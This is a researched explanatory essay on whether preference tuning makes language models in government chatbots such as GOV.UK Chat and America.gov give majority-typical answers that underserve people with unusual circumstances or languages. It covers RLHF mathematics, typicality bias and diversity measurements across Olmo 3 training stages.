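# Do AI models tuned toward typical answers underserve minorities in public services?

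## Typical answers, unusual cases and AI in public services

A language model is a program that writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Governments have started using these models to answer the public's questions about official guidance. A parent in Britain can ask GOV.UK Chat about childcare in everyday words, and an American can ask America.gov how to replace a Social Security card. The models' developers tune them towards the answers that most raters prefer. Critics worry that this tuning serves most people well but fails people in unusual circumstances, such as a parent who cannot work because they care for a disabled relative. They also worry about people whose language has few speakers. If many agencies rely on the same model, someone it fails at one agency may have the same problem at another.

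In this debate, "minority" means people whose circumstances or language are uncommon among the users of a service. Many of them do not belong to an ethnic or religious minority, and a member of an ethnic minority may have an ordinary tax question.

### How a model comes to have a typical answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens along the way gives the probability of the whole answer. So for any question there is a spread of possible answers, some much likelier than others, and the single most probable one is the mode. (It usually makes sense to count answers that differ only in wording as the same answer.)

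Suppose someone asks what free childcare they can get and gives no details. A model might put 70% of its probability on describing the hours for working parents, 20% on describing the scheme for families on low incomes and 10% on asking about the family. These figures are invented. If the software draws answers in proportion to these probabilities, about seven in ten people who ask will see the first description. If training has pushed nearly all the probability onto that description, nearly everyone will see it, and the model is mode-seeking. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the question leaves out the person's circumstances.

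The first stage of training, on a very large amount of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions like those on a form, since both occur in the text it learned from. All the later tuning that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example questions with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable.

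Preference tuning, the stage critics have in mind, comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two or more answers to one question and raters choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant to make answers with high predicted scores more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In their standard mathematical form, both methods also keep the assistant fairly close to the model it started from, so an answer that was already common and also pleases raters becomes even more common.

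Raters often do not know who asked a question, so they have to imagine the asker, and they will tend to imagine someone ordinary. They may well prefer a short, confident answer for the ordinary case to a longer one full of exceptions. But developers can instruct raters to reward answers that mention the exceptions or ask about the person first, and preference tuning will then push the model in that direction. Post-training also includes other kinds of work, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. Finding out whether a given assistant neglects unusual people therefore requires testing it, not just knowing that its developer used RLHF.

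### Three complaints that need different tests

Much of the public debate mixes together three complaints that have different causes. A service can pass a test for one and still fail badly on another.

One complaint is that the model gives everyone the answer that suits most people. The people at risk are atypical cases, whose circumstances call for a different answer. A tester can check for this by asking the same question with and without an unusual fact that changes the correct answer, then seeing whether the reply changes as the rules require. A model's steerability is how well it adjusts in this way. The reply to the version without that fact is also worth scoring, because a good default answer warns of exceptions or asks for the missing fact. Showing that preference tuning caused a failure also requires comparing the tuned model with its base model, and an agency that has bought a commercial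 assistant seldom has access to the base model.

A model may work worse in Somali than in English, even for a person whose circumstances are ordinary, because it was trained on far less Somali. Low-resource languages have little digital text for training models or little data for evaluating them. The base model is probably weak in such a language before tuning, though tuning could widen or narrow the gap. A test for the effect of language keeps the case and the correct answer fixed and changes only the language.

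The remaining complaint concerns monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or closely related ones. One person could then receive a wrong or negative outcome from every agency they deal with, which researchers call systemic failure. Each agency's accuracy score cannot reveal this. Suppose three agencies each get one person in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, all three get about one person in a thousand wrong. If the errors fall on the same people, the figure is one hundred in a thousand, though each agency is still 90% accurate. Testing for systemic failure therefore requires following the same people across agencies. The people whom the shared model fails need not be unusual in any way that they or anyone else would recognise.

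A carer who writes in Somali to three agencies could get a wrong answer from each one's AI model. Improving the model's Somali will not help her if it interpreted her message correctly but gave the rule for non-carers, and handling exceptions more carefully will not help if it misinterpreted her Somali. If all three agencies bought the same system, a complaint to one may correct only that agency's answer.

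### Why more varied answers would not fix this

Tuning can make a model's output less varied, but more variety would not serve minorities better on most questions about benefits, because there is normally one right answer for each person once the relevant facts about them are known. Benefits are usually entitlements, which government owes to everyone who meets the conditions, with no fixed number of places.

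In England, for example, both members of a couple must normally work to get the free childcare hours for working parents. But a couple can also qualify if one works and the other receives Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. Suppose a hundred couples with one earner ask whether they qualify, and eight of them receive Carer's Allowance but none mentions it. The right answer is yes for those eight couples and no for the other ninety-two.

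A model that always says no is right for ninety-two of the one hundred couples and wrong for all eight carers. Suppose the model instead varies its answers, saying yes 8% of the time to match the true share, without finding out who qualifies. It is then right for about eighty-five couples. On average, fewer than one of the eight carers gets the correct answer, and about seven couples who do not qualify are told that they do. Varying the answers therefore makes the service worse for the majority and barely helps the minority. If the model asked each couple one follow-up question about Carer's Allowance, it could answer all one hundred correctly.

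The example also shows how a respectable average can hide the problem, since 92% accuracy looks fine until someone counts the carers separately.

Variety does matter for some public-service questions. There is no single right answer when a school leaver asks which careers to consider, or when a council officer asks what objections residents might raise to a plan. A model that always offers the same few suggestions leaves out people whose outlook is less common. Some decisions also involve official discretion, or rules that experts interpret differently. But evidence that tuned models write more uniform essays, or express a narrower range of opinions, does not by itself show that they misstate benefit rules to carers, which would need to be tested with carers.

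### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, sets a high standard for its chat tool. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) says, "We're building this for everyone." The service tested the tool in two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 users asked 26,000 questions, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It made the tool available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May.

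Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), reports that more than 7,800 people used the tool in the weeks after the quiet release and asked more than 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Some conversations may have been long, but the average of about two questions per person suggests that many people ask something, read the reply and leave, so the default answer is most of the service they get. These early users were also self-selected, and few compared with the app's 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

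GOV.UK Chat draws its answers only from GOV.UK guidance and links to the pages it used. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens, which explain what the tool is for, warn that AI can make mistakes and set out how the service uses conversation data. Grounding answers in official pages should reduce invented rules. It helps less with atypical cases, because a page may contain both the ordinary rule and the exception, and the model still has to mention the exception to the person it applies to. A wrong answer may come from the model's tuning, but the software may also have fetched the wrong page, or the guidance may never have covered the case.

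Officially, the tool "does not attempt to provide advice", but the government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among the questions it can handle. Answering the second half of that question requires applying rules to a person's circumstances. According to the release, the tool directs people to calculators and a benefits eligibility checker, which offers a partial solution. A form that asks everyone the same questions will identify a carer who never thought to mention that she is one, provided the tool's reply sends her to the form before it discourages her. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK said the charity would be concerned about any information that could dissuade people from requesting social security.

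Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, relays a report in *The Times* that the chatbot gave the tax expert Dan Neidle misleading answers about capital gains tax and the eligibility thresholds for tax-free childcare. These errors are reasons to doubt the chatbot's general reliability, but they do not show whether people with unusual circumstances fare worse than others, or whether tuning contributed.

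GOV.UK Chat may make it harder for people with unusual cases to get the right answer, because it tells users not to share personal information and filters out what they do share. A government spokesperson told Big Issue that the system blocks details such as email addresses and phone numbers. A disability or immigration status is a different kind of information, but a cautious user could easily think the warning covers it too and leave out the detail that changes the answer. A tester could check whether this happens by watching what real people type.

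The tool runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments* identifies the model and adds that the first version used ChatGPT. Trendall also names Claude as the model at launch, but the launch announcement and the press release don't mention a model. Two versions of Claude may have gone through different post-training, so a test result for one may not apply to the other.

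For now the service supports only English and needs an iPhone with iOS 16 or later or a phone with Android 10 or later, Big Issue reports. Users must also sign in with a GOV.UK One Login account. For many speakers of other languages, the immediate problem is therefore the lack of a service in their language rather than the quality of answers in, say, Polish or Urdu, which are not yet officially supported. Answer quality is already a concern for people who write in English as a second language. Lizzie Cho, who runs a charity in North Kensington, expects the tool to suit people with higher levels of literacy and fears that the most marginalised might miss out. The Government Digital Service says it will explore a web version. In its roadmap, *GOV.UK app*, it also promises a more conversational tool by March 2027 that guides users to fuller answers. This could help people with atypical cases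 a good deal if the tool also asks them about themselves.

### America.gov

The American service is newer and more ambitious. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 with an executive order that calls it "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government", as quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, operates it. The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026).

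In Kelly (2026), *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, Google confirms that the site uses its Gemini models. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told reporters that the site also uses Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, notes that the site does not prominently identify its models. Because the site uses two models, a tester who repeats a question cannot assume that the same model will answer it.

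Anyone with a web browser can use America.gov without an account. Oberoi lists English, Spanish and French for spoken questions. People can also upload a PDF of an official letter and ask about it. But a system can accept a question in Spanish and still get the rule wrong more often than it does in English.

The site handles personal circumstances in nearly the opposite way to GOV.UK Chat. It invites users to be specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", as Scribner quotes it. That should bring out more of the relevant facts, but users still have to know which circumstances count, and people in rare situations often do not know that a special rule exists.

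So far America.gov only answers questions and links to official pages. Forms, applications and renewals should follow in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. This threshold makes sense for the builders, who will want to connect the busiest services first. But a small programme for an uncommon need may fall below it, and its users would then benefit least from the site.

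The plans also create a new way for one error to be repeated. *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026) describes a future step in which a newly married person uploads one certificate and it reaches every agency that needs it. This would save a lot of trips, but if the system misreads an unusual foreign certificate, the mistake could reach every agency too. Federal agencies may also come to share models for their internal work, since GSA (2025) has agreed a deal that offers them Google's AI tools at $0.47 per agency.

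Test results for such a service can go out of date quickly. Stan reports that within hours of its launch, America.gov began refusing "political questions" after its answers had contradicted the president. Operators can change a service's answers without retraining the underlying model, so testers need to record the date of each test and repeat the important cases.

Britain is keeping its helplines open, and the American order keeps phone, mail and walk-in service, as Kniep notes. These older channels give people with unusual cases a valuable second route, but they help only those who suspect that the first answer was wrong.

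## How preference tuning amplifies the majority's answer

When 55% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model tuned on their choices can end up giving that answer 88% of the time, or 98%, depending on a single setting. This follows from the standard mathematics of preference tuning. Tuning amplifies whatever most raters prefer, so it can help or harm people with unusual circumstances.

### From raters' choices to a reward

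Suppose the childcare question comes from a couple with one earner who mention nothing else about themselves. Answer A is that both partners must normally work. Answer B adds the exception for Carer's Allowance. A developer shows the two answers to many raters, and a share p of them prefers A.

The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for each answer, r(A) and r(B). The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

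p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B)

Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that a rater prefers A. An 80/20 split gives odds of 4 to 1 and a reward gap of about 1.39, while a 55/45 split gives odds of 1.22 to 1 and a gap of 0.20. Anyone who knew the two scores could calculate the raters' split exactly, so the reward model has not yet exaggerated the majority's preference.

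### From the reward to the model's answers

The developer then adjusts the assistant to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To compute it here, divide the tuned model's probability for each answer by the base model's, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the tuned model gives. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets its weight. (In practice the starting model has usually had some supervised fine-tuning already. That changes the base odds but not the formula.)

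With two answers there is only one number to choose, the tuned model's probability of giving A. Call it q, and call the base model's probability b. Moving a little probability from B to A raises the average reward at the rate r(A) − r(B). It also changes the penalty, at the rate β × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(b / (1 − b))], which rises as q rises. The best q is the point where the two rates are equal, because any further step costs more than it earns:

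ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Putting in the reward gap from the raters' choices gives

q / (1 − q) = b / (1 − b) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

So the tuned odds equal the base model's odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the raters' odds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result, which covers both RLHF and DPO because the two methods have the same optimum.

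If β were 1 and the base model had no preference between the answers, the tuned model would reproduce the raters' split. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. An 80/20 split at β = 0.1 becomes 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one. With equal base odds, the formula gives these probabilities for answer A:

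| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The tenth power is like a voting rule that polls ten raters at a time, independently, and counts only unanimous votes. If raters split 55/45 in favour of A, 88% of the unanimous votes will be for A.

The result also depends on how likely the base model was to give each answer. Suppose it was ten times as likely to give B as A. At β = 0.1, a 55/45 split multiplies A's odds by 7.4, so B stays slightly ahead at about 57%. At β = 0.05, the same split multiplies A's odds by 55, and A rises to about 85%. A weaker penalty gives more weight to the raters' majority and less to what was common in the training text, and neither has any built-in connection to the rules on childcare.

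The result extends to more than two answers if raters' preferences fit a generalised form of Bradley-Terry. Tuning then multiplies each answer's base probability by the share of raters who like it best, raised to the power 1/β. An answer can dominate without being the majority's favourite. If four answers are the favourites of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of raters, and the base model gives them equal probability, tuning at β = 0.1 raises the first to about 75%.

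The majority here is a majority of raters, who may have little in common with the people using the service. If 60% of raters prefer answer B, the same arithmetic makes the model give B 98% of the time, and nearly every couple hears about Carer's Allowance. The formula also applies to each question separately. A question that mentions Carer's Allowance has its own base probabilities and rewards, and the mathematics doesn't require the tuned model to ignore that detail. The formula most directly predicts a more uniform default answer. How well users can steer the model away from that default depends on how well the reward model scores answers to questions that contain unusual facts, and raters may have seen few such questions.

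### Raters who like familiar text

The formula above needs raters to lean one way, but they may lean for reasons unrelated to the substance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that reads as familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology, for instance that people tend to judge text they can process easily as more truthful. Since a base model gives conventional text a high probability, they use the logarithm of that probability as a measure of familiarity:

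reward = true usefulness + α × ln(base probability)

Here α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the same objective gives an optimum in which each answer's probability is proportional to

(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness / β)

The base model's probability now counts twice, once through the KL penalty and again through the raters' preference for typical answers. If two answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, so only the base model's probabilities separate them. Suppose the base model splits 60/40 between them. Without typicality bias, tuning keeps that split. With α/β = 5, tuning raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the sixth power, and the split becomes about 92/8.

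This could affect carers even if raters had no objection to answer B. If most web pages about childcare give only the ordinary rule, the model is already less likely to give B before preference tuning, and the bias makes B even less likely.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which answers have separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

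They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets, so that dataset provides little evidence about human taste.

A preference for typical text therefore looks real, but I would not read α/β = 5 as a measured strength. Equally correct answers may not be equally useful, and a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Dividing 0.57 by a β of 0.1 gives a ratio of 5.7 that applies only to an answer one token long. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the weight on the total is 0.0057, so the exponent is 1.06 and a 60/40 split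 becomes about 61/39. Even at β = 0.01, the split would reach only about 65/35.

### Whether the objective itself specifies collapse

People often attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty above is a reverse KL divergence because it averages over the tuned model's answers. Forward KL averages over answers from the distribution that the model is compared with. The difference matters when a model cannot match its target.

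Suppose the target is an 80/20 split between two answers, but the model can manage only 99/1 or 50/50. Reverse KL is 0.18 for 99/1 and 0.22 for 50/50, so minimizing it selects 99/1. Forward KL is 0.43 for 99/1 and 0.19 for 50/50, so minimizing it selects 50/50, because it heavily penalizes neglecting an answer that the target gives a fifth of the time. Reverse KL is therefore commonly called mode-seeking, and forward KL mode-covering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this contrast to distinguish reinforcement learning, which minimizes reverse KL, from supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL.

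Reinforcement learning targets the optimum derived earlier. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model's shortfall from the best achievable score equals β times its reverse KL divergence from that optimum.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that collapse usually comes from the target distribution rather than the direction of the divergence. A language model is flexible enough to match an 80/20 target exactly, and both divergences are then zero. But under common settings, the target already has nearly all its probability on one answer, so more computing power or a better training algorithm would bring the model closer to collapse.

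Their first route to such a target is a small difference in reward. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. The second route is equal reward, which is common when a computer checks answers and gives every correct one a score of 1. Tuning then leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged from the base model, whatever the value of β. "Collapse" is a strong word for this second case, since tuning only preserves an existing imbalance, but a correct answer that the base model rarely gave still becomes no more likely relative to one it gave often.

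GX-Chen and colleagues also work out when a better but rarer answer overtakes a more common one. In a small simulation, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and the other, which the starting model gave less often, had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch to the rarer answer at β = 0.132, and in the trained model it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Developers could use a forward KL penalty instead, but that does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy can still receive nearly all the probability if its reward lead is large enough relative to β. But the choice of penalty can matter a lot in practice. With an 80/20 split among raters, equal base odds and β = 0.1, the less popular answer has about a 3.5% chance at the forward penalty's optimum, compared with about one in a million under the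 usual reverse penalty.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They prove that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the base model does, because the optimum multiplies the base probability by an exponential, which is always positive.

Both results are correct, because the papers mean different things by collapse. For someone using a public service, a one-in-a-million chance is practically the same as no chance. GOV.UK Chat received about 15,000 questions in its first weeks. If all of them had been the childcare question, with the million-to-one odds above, the less popular answer would have had about a 1.4% chance of appearing even once. A non-zero probability is still useful to developers, because changing the prompt may bring a suppressed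 answer back. Prompting methods such as verbalized sampling try to do this.

Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the narrowing or holds it back. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing average reward causes the loss and that the penalty only works against it. In their analysis, the size of each answer's update depends on how often the model already gives that answer, so an early lead tends to grow even between equally good answers. When they used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a program to move around a grid with several equally rewarding regions, the program ended up concentrating on just one.

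The formula supports Sinha and colleagues on the basic point. Without any penalty, always giving the top-scoring answer earns the highest average reward, so the penalty is what keeps the model giving other answers too. The complaint from Slocum and colleagues is better understood as a criticism of the penalty's design. A single β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the base model, so a developer cannot increase one without the other. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, has a separate setting for each.

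### The case for sharpening

Amplifying the majority's answer makes sense when the minority of raters have made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and say that researchers think much of this disagreement is random noise.

Suppose all of that disagreement came from independent mistakes by equally careful raters. Two raters who each picked the better answer about 75% of the time would disagree 37% of the time. A model that copied their split would give the worse answer to one person in four, while a model tuned at β = 0.1, with equal base odds, would give it less than once in 70,000 answers. Sharpening works here like a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than any one voter.

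Slocum and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, with different amounts of sharpening and tested it on mathematics problems. Standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. More varied models did better on hard problems when given many attempts, because they tried different approaches and only one had to succeed. A person asking about a benefit normally reads one answer and has no marking scheme for picking the best of 128 attempts, so the single-attempt results are more relevant.

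But the defence depends on the errors being independent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that annotators can make the same mistakes, and that their working conditions encourage this. Many are paid a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. Even without time pressure, evaluators in one study the paper describes missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries. If 70% of raters wrongly believed that a couple with one earner could never qualify for free childcare, tuning at β = 0.1 would favour the wrong answer by nearly 5,000 to one.

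Raters may also disagree because they picture different people asking, without any of them making a mistake. An 80/20 split looks the same in the data whether it comes from carelessness, a shared misconception or different assumptions about who is asking, and β sharpens it equally in each case. A developer can partly separate these causes by asking the same raters again, then giving them the official guidance and a description of the person asking. Careless answers will often change on a second reading, and misconceptions should become less common once raters have read the guidance.

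For questions about entitlements, sharpening is a good policy if the developer has first made sure that most raters choose the right answer for the person described, but a bad one if raters have to guess who is asking. The argument that minority ratings are noise is weaker for questions of opinion, because a rater may have meant to express a minority view.

### Where real training departs from the formula

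The formula describes a perfectly trained model with a perfectly fitted reward. Real training falls short of this in several ways, some of which amplify the majority's answer more than the formula predicts and others less.

With three or more answers, the one with the highest reward may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose the childcare example has a third answer, C, which explains only the Carer's Allowance route. 55% of raters imagine an ordinary couple and rank the answers A, B, C, while 45% imagine carers and rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B is everyone's first or second choice. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest reward. At β = 0.1 and with equal base probabilities, the tuned model is about 200 times as likely to give B as A. If raters had compared only A and B, it would give A 88% of the time.

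*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains this behaviour by comparing RLHF to a Borda count, a voting system that scores options by their average rank. Here the system helps carers, but it would not if fewer raters imagined carers. The paper warns that averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry also cannot represent circular preferences. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

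The reward model also rarely has a reliable estimate of p for any particular question. It learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to generalize from similar questions, so it may score answers about a rare circumstance as if they were about the common case it resembles. If every recorded comparison of two answers goes the same way, the fitted odds are infinite and no positive β can limit their effect. In practice, developers stop training well before that point, which leaves the model closer to where it started and usually means less sharpening than the formula predicts.

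The penalty varies. Some early RLHF systems adjusted β during training to keep the model at a chosen distance from its starting point. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, modern practice has returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning on checkable answers have no KL term. A model may go through both kinds of training, and then no single β describes it.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimum in the same way as dividing β by ten. Even if a supplier publishes β, an agency that doesn't know the reward scale cannot work out how strongly tuning favoured the majority's answer.

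## Testing whether tuning has narrowed a model

Researchers who have copies of a model from before and after post-training can measure how much variety it lost. They ask each copy the same question many times and compare the spread of answers. Most of these tests find a large loss, but part of it is just wrong answers disappearing. The loss also depends on the training examples as well as the tuning method.

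### How to run the test

The tester needs at least two checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training, including the base model and the finished assistant. The tester might give each checkpoint the childcare question from a couple with one earner 16 or 50 times, in a fresh conversation each time. A small sample can easily miss a rare answer. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 44% chance of never appearing in 16 tries and an 8% chance in 50.

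The base model and the assistant have to be sampled at the same settings. Most model software has a temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely when it is below 1 and evens out the probabilities when it is above 1. At 0.6, a 70/30 choice between two tokens becomes about 80/20. A tester who ran the base model at 1 and the assistant at 0.6 would mistake an effect of the setting for an effect of training.

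Answers can vary in wording without varying in meaning, so the two need separate measures. "You both need to work" and "each of you must have a job" share few words but state the same rule. Measures of wording count the different word sequences in the answers. Measures of meaning usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Two texts get a similarity score close to 1 if their embeddings nearly match and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. A common measure of semantic diversity is 1 minus this score, averaged over all pairs of answers.

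Embeddings give only a rough measure of how similar answers are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Embedding scores correlated with those ratings at 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding scores can also improve without much real change in the answers. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), fine-tuning models to write maths problems and essay feedback cut the embedding similarity between outputs by 21%, but barely changed how often they offered each kind of help. Testers of a benefits service would do better to sort answers by what they tell the person, because "you qualify" and "you do not qualify" can have similar embeddings.

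The tester should then remove the wrong answers and measure again, since frequent errors raise a base model's diversity score. Finally, the tester tells the model to answer from another outlook and checks whether it can. A narrow default does less harm if users can easily steer the model away from it.

### Olmo 3 at each stage of tuning

Few developers release a model's base version along with every later stage, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

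The checkpoints come from the same base model, trained in three ways. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other AI models. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. Both kinds then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL.

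This table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The base model's 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

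Tuning often made wording more varied while making meaning less varied. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who looked only at wording would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied. The stories also improved, according to an AI judge that preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

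RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less accurate. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Other comparisons also found that base models are more varied. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found this consistently across eight base models and their tuned versions, and found that larger tuned models were narrower than smaller ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models' continuations of Reddit conversations varied more in both wording and meaning.

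### How much of the loss is only lost errors

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. For example, if tuning reduced the first figure by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, half of the loss would persist among correct answers and the other half would come from removing errors.

The share varied widely between tasks. Removing errors accounted for about 17% of the loss on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 36% to 43% on mathematics, 62% on one set of programming problems, and more than 90% on another.

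Even the narrowing among correct answers may do no harm in a benefits service, where each person normally needs one right answer.

This check is impossible for questions without a right answer, where lost variety is most worrying. On PRISM, one of the sets the researchers used to look for a single perspective on contested topics, Think's semantic diversity fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its two teachers, whose answers could not cover the range of people's views. But in their detailed results, Instruct, which had broader training data, also finished 78% below the base model. Think fell by 80% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, so a drop of this size can occur without any loss of viewpoints. An AI judge also preferred the tuned models' PRISM answers more than 80% of the time, so some of the base model's variety probably came from poor answers.

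The two tuned models differed on another measure, which used a classifier to estimate whether one answer contradicts another. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or mere incoherence.

Narrowing also makes repeating a question less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate. Someone who doubts a tuned model's answer and repeats the question may well get the same mistake, which could make the answer look more reliable.

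Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, to test whether doing so made the answers less varied. They conclude that this recovered no diversity, which their figures support on most tasks but not on summaries. In summaries of one set of news articles, skipping the reasoning raised the finished Think model's diversity from 0.09 to 0.22 but reduced quality by 48%, so the extra variety was probably not worth having.

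### Training examples as well as method

In both of the full Olmo 3 routes, the largest loss of diversity came during SFT, before the preference tuning that critics usually blame for narrow answers. Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training, but Think lost 62% of its diversity during SFT and Instruct lost 38%. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of models that wrote the example answers explains much of this difference. If two related models write nearly all the examples, a model that learns to imitate them will have a narrow range too.

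The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through SFT. The broader examples therefore restored some of the lost variety, typically about 40%. DPO then removed much of this gain, and the two routes ended with similar levels of variety. This evidence suggests that broader examples affect when a model narrows more than how much variety it has at the end of training.

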